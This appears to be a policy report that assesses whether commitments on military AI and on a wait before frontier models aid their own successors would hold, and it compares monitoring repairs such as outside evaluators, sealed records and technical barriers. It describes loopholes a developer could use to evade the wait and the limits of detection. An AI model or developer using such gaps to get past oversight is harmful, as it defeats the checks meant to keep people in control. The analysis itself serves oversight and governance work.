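| Response time | Months to years (assumed) | Weeks to months (assumed) |
| Incentives | Leaders want to keep this decision for themselves | Autonomy is valuable when jamming cuts off the operator |
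| Who can lift it | Either president, secretly, within hours (assumed) | Either president, secretly, within hours (assumed) |

Both undertakings fail the timing test, so they can be stable only if the governments want to keep them.

Nuclear states probably have their own reasons to keep humans in control of launch decisions. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up control over the state's most consequential act and gains nothing by it in peacetime. Shanahan found no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". This commitment will probably hold to the end of 2027 (moderate confidence).

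That verdict depends on how long a leader has to decide. Suppose warning of an attack leaves 25 minutes and the human procedure takes 15, so people can decide with ten minutes to spare. If the warning shrinks to ten minutes, a government may fear losing its weapons before anyone can order their use, and may be tempted to automate the response. AI could add to this fear without controlling any weapon. Shanahan warns that systems able to track submarines and mobile launchers could make a state doubt that its forces would survive a first strike.

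The weakest condition on the nuclear side is the line, which covers the launch but not the information behind it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many other sensors and networks feed into them. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they see, and people under stress tend to trust machines too much. A president could therefore keep to the agreement by making the final decision personally, but base that decision on false information from an AI system.

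A draft of an American declaration on military AI went further, calling for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the published version dropped this passage and does not mention nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had used nearly the same wording in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, which does not mention AI.

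Restoring "informing" in a joint statement would be an easy fix. Each state could then require its own analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, as Shanahan recommends for the United States. This would mostly take staff time and would cause some delay in a crisis. However, neither government could check the other's compliance, and analysts could not disclose AI influence they didn't know about.

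The undertaking on other military force is not stable, and confidence in this verdict is high. It may hold for some time if neither side has a reason to break it. But nobody has agreed on its wording, so outsiders can't detect a breach, and armed forces have a practical reason to let weapons finish an attack after losing contact. The verdict would change only if the governments supplied a text and some means of checking compliance.

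The easiest first step is a written text. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could state which attacks need a human decision, how specific that decision must be and how soon it expires. The main drawbacks would be the time spent negotiating and the loss of ambiguity, which both governments may value. They could raise suspected breaches through the channel for AI incidents that they agreed in September to set up, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

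Even with a text and a telephone line, each side would still have to rely on the other's word. Sealed records of each attack could support a peacetime norm and deter habitual careless approval, but they would help little in a short war, which could end before inspectors opened any of them.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a "speed limit" on it as one of five principles for legislation. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The other four principles are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with employee-like access inside each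 company, and pacing the frontier of AI more generally.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve future models' capabilities. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports.

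To judge how tempting it is to break the rule, an assessor needs to know how much a developer would gain by skipping a wait. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one. A developer that skips a wait of *w* days gets (*s* − 1) × *w* days ahead of one that observes it. The table assumes that *s* is 1.3, a new frontier model appears every four months, and a decisive lead is 180 days. The lengths of the waits come from sources.

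| Wait | Gain from skipping it once | Skipped waits needed for a decisive lead | Time to advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 days | 43 | 14 years |
| 60 days | 18 days | 10 | 40 months |
| 90 days | 27 days | 7 | 28 months |

These times are long because each breach gains so little. They would be shorter if faster research also brought forward the next model, and longer if rivals copied the violator's methods. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress that includes the first of these effects. In it, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A developer that skipped every wait while its rivals observed them might therefore be ahead by about that much. Lifland stresses that these medians are very uncertain.

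| Condition | Estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Line | No use in capability research for 60–90 days, or 14 in Anthropic's version | Sourced |
| Breakout time | Seconds, since the company already has the model | Assumed |
| Time to advantage | 28–40 months for the 60–90 day wait | Assumed |
| Detection time | 3 months with evaluators inside the company | Assumed |
| Response time | 3 months | Assumed |
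| Incentives | 18–27 days gained per skipped wait, or 4 in Anthropic's version | Assumed |
| Who can lift it | Anthropic alone for its own version; Congress or an agency for a law | Sourced |

Anthropic will probably observe its 14-day wait until the end of 2027. Confidence is moderate because the rule sets the company back only about four days of progress per model, but it is an experiment the company can end at any time. No developer is yet required to observe the 60-to-90-day wait. If it became law for every leading developer, with evaluators in place, it would easily pass the timing test, because detection and response together take six months and gaining a decisive lead takes at least 28 months. Confidence in this second judgment is low because a developer could probably comply with the wording while avoiding most of the delay.

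The size of a decisive lead affects how much monitoring the law would need. If a decisive lead is six months, then on Lifland's figures a developer that skipped every wait undetected would not gain one before AI could automate nearly all white-collar work, so the rule could be stable without monitoring. If three months is enough, the violator would gain a decisive lead before that point, and the rule fails for any developer that has no outside evaluators.

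#### Objections to the wait

Critics who want a slower pace think the 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a loss of control. Six such waits would gain 84 days, even on the generous assumption that progress stops during each one. Lifland's modelling suggests a much smaller gain, about two weeks for automating AI research and four for automating white-collar work, because researchers keep working with the older model.

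Häggström also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland shares the concern about China but thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. In the meantime, Lifland would prefer a longer wait and is more favorable than Amodei to limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

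*Agreements Have a Clock* supports the point about international agreement. In one of its simulations, a leading country makes its developers wait before using new models for research, while its rival keeps racing. The leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls, but the global chance rises. The wait slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets the rival catch up at a dangerous stage. This result depends on the assumption that the rival is six months behind, but it is a serious objection to one country imposing a long wait alone.

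David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of Axios reporting. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests the companies may want rules to block new competitors. That criticism fits mandatory audits better than the wait, because a small company may struggle to pay for audits, whereas a newcomer whose models are behind the frontier would not have to wait.

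In September, Sacks argued that product liability, not a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, agrees that it is not enough, because the incentives are misaligned (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*), so a law may be a long way off.

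#### Closing the gap in the wording

The weakest condition is "significantly greater capabilities". A developer that improves its model in a dozen small steps a year could argue that no single step is significant, and so never wait. Measurement is unlikely to settle whether a step is significant. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, even though METR's staff had far more access than most outsiders. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

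The wording about purpose has a similar gap. Anthropic's version covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so staff could immediately use the new model to make the company's software more reliable, and that software might then speed up capability research.

The easiest fix would be to apply the 60-day wait to every new version of a model. Research teams would then work only with models at least 60 days old, and nobody would have to decide whether an improvement was significant. The company could add a technical barrier by keeping each new version off its research machines until the 60 days had passed. Releasing a version early would require two keys, one of them held by an outside evaluator, who would check a date and a version number rather than measure the model's intelligence.

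The barrier would delay harmless updates too, including ones that fix faults or make the model safer. It would not cover machines the evaluator did not know about. It also would not stop researchers from asking the new model for ideas in an ordinary chat window and then trying them out with the old one.

### Comparing the repairs

We can compare the repairs by applying each one to the developer's approval rule, in the case where unsupervised research is twice as fast. Without any repair, the chance of detecting a breach in time is 45 per cent. Every percentage below is assumed.

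| Repair | Main cost | What it leaves exposed | Chance of timely detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split authority, with twice as many reports from staff | About half a full-time job | Two careless or loyal approvers | 50% |
| A technical barrier that takes three months to remove | Less flexibility in an emergency | Machines outside the barrier | 58% |
| Sealed records that cover 80% of routes, not 50% | Record-keeping and an outside body | Staged approvals and unrecorded acts | 63% |
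| Outside evaluators who cover 70% of routes | Staff, access and some risk to trade secrets | Redacted evidence and withdrawn access | 72% |
| Reciprocal limits | Freedom to move ahead of rivals, and the work of watching them | Competitors outside the agreement | 45% |
| Notice before withdrawal | Freedom to change course quickly | Secret breaches | 45% |

The calculation for the barrier assumes that removing it leaves the same kinds of evidence as the breach itself. Evaluators have a 30 per cent chance each month of finding a breach on the routes they cover. Adding the wider sealed records raises the total chance to 82 per cent.

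Split authority does more than the table shows, because its main benefit is that the second person can refuse. Reciprocal limits reduce what each side loses by holding back, and advance notice warns others of an open withdrawal, but neither helps detect a secret breach, so the percentages for both stay the same.

Outside evaluators do best in this example, and METR's work at Anthropic indicates how much labor they need. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, and METR accepted no payment from Anthropic (Bot Mutiny). That much labor costs very little compared with a frontier model. But a new assessment of the same length (77 days) could end after a 60-day wait had passed. Evaluators would need continuous access to catch a breach while it was happening.

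The same assessment shows the main weakness of this repair. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic did so to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on redacted material. Outsiders therefore learned METR's conclusions but could not check most of the reasoning.

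### Errors an assessor is likely to make

Before counting a month without reported breaches in a rule's favour, an assessor should ask whether anyone had an opportunity and a reason to break it. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, so its 14-day wait may not apply to a major new model for months. If nobody reports a breach in that time, the most likely reason may be that nobody had occasion to break the rule. The nuclear undertaking has the same problem on a larger scale, because years of peace do not show what either government would do with ten minutes' warning.

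Assessors also tend to score the text of a rule instead of its enforcement. Perez gives the example of a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and became trapped, his shirt tightening around his neck. The safeguard was complete on paper, since the escalator had a marked stop button and anyone present had the authority to press it. But riders passed for more than twenty minutes before an employee did so, and the man died ten days later. A better assessment of a rule on human approval would measure how often approvers refuse and how quickly they can halt an agent in a drill.

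The length of a delay can be equally misleading. Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, three times as long as its 14-day wait. But in Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. The postponement may still have been worthwhile, since Anthropic says it freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

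Relying on the holder's public account is another mistake. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version, which put the central estimate just below two but said the company had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was arguably accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the acceleration was well below two.

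Finally, averaging the conditions into a single score is safe only where one condition can substitute for another, as when a developer's fear of a failed training run makes up for poor monitoring. The Trump–Xi understanding would get a respectable average for the rank of the people who made it and the new channel between the two governments. But without an agreed text nobody can identify a breach, and high marks on other conditions do not make up for that.
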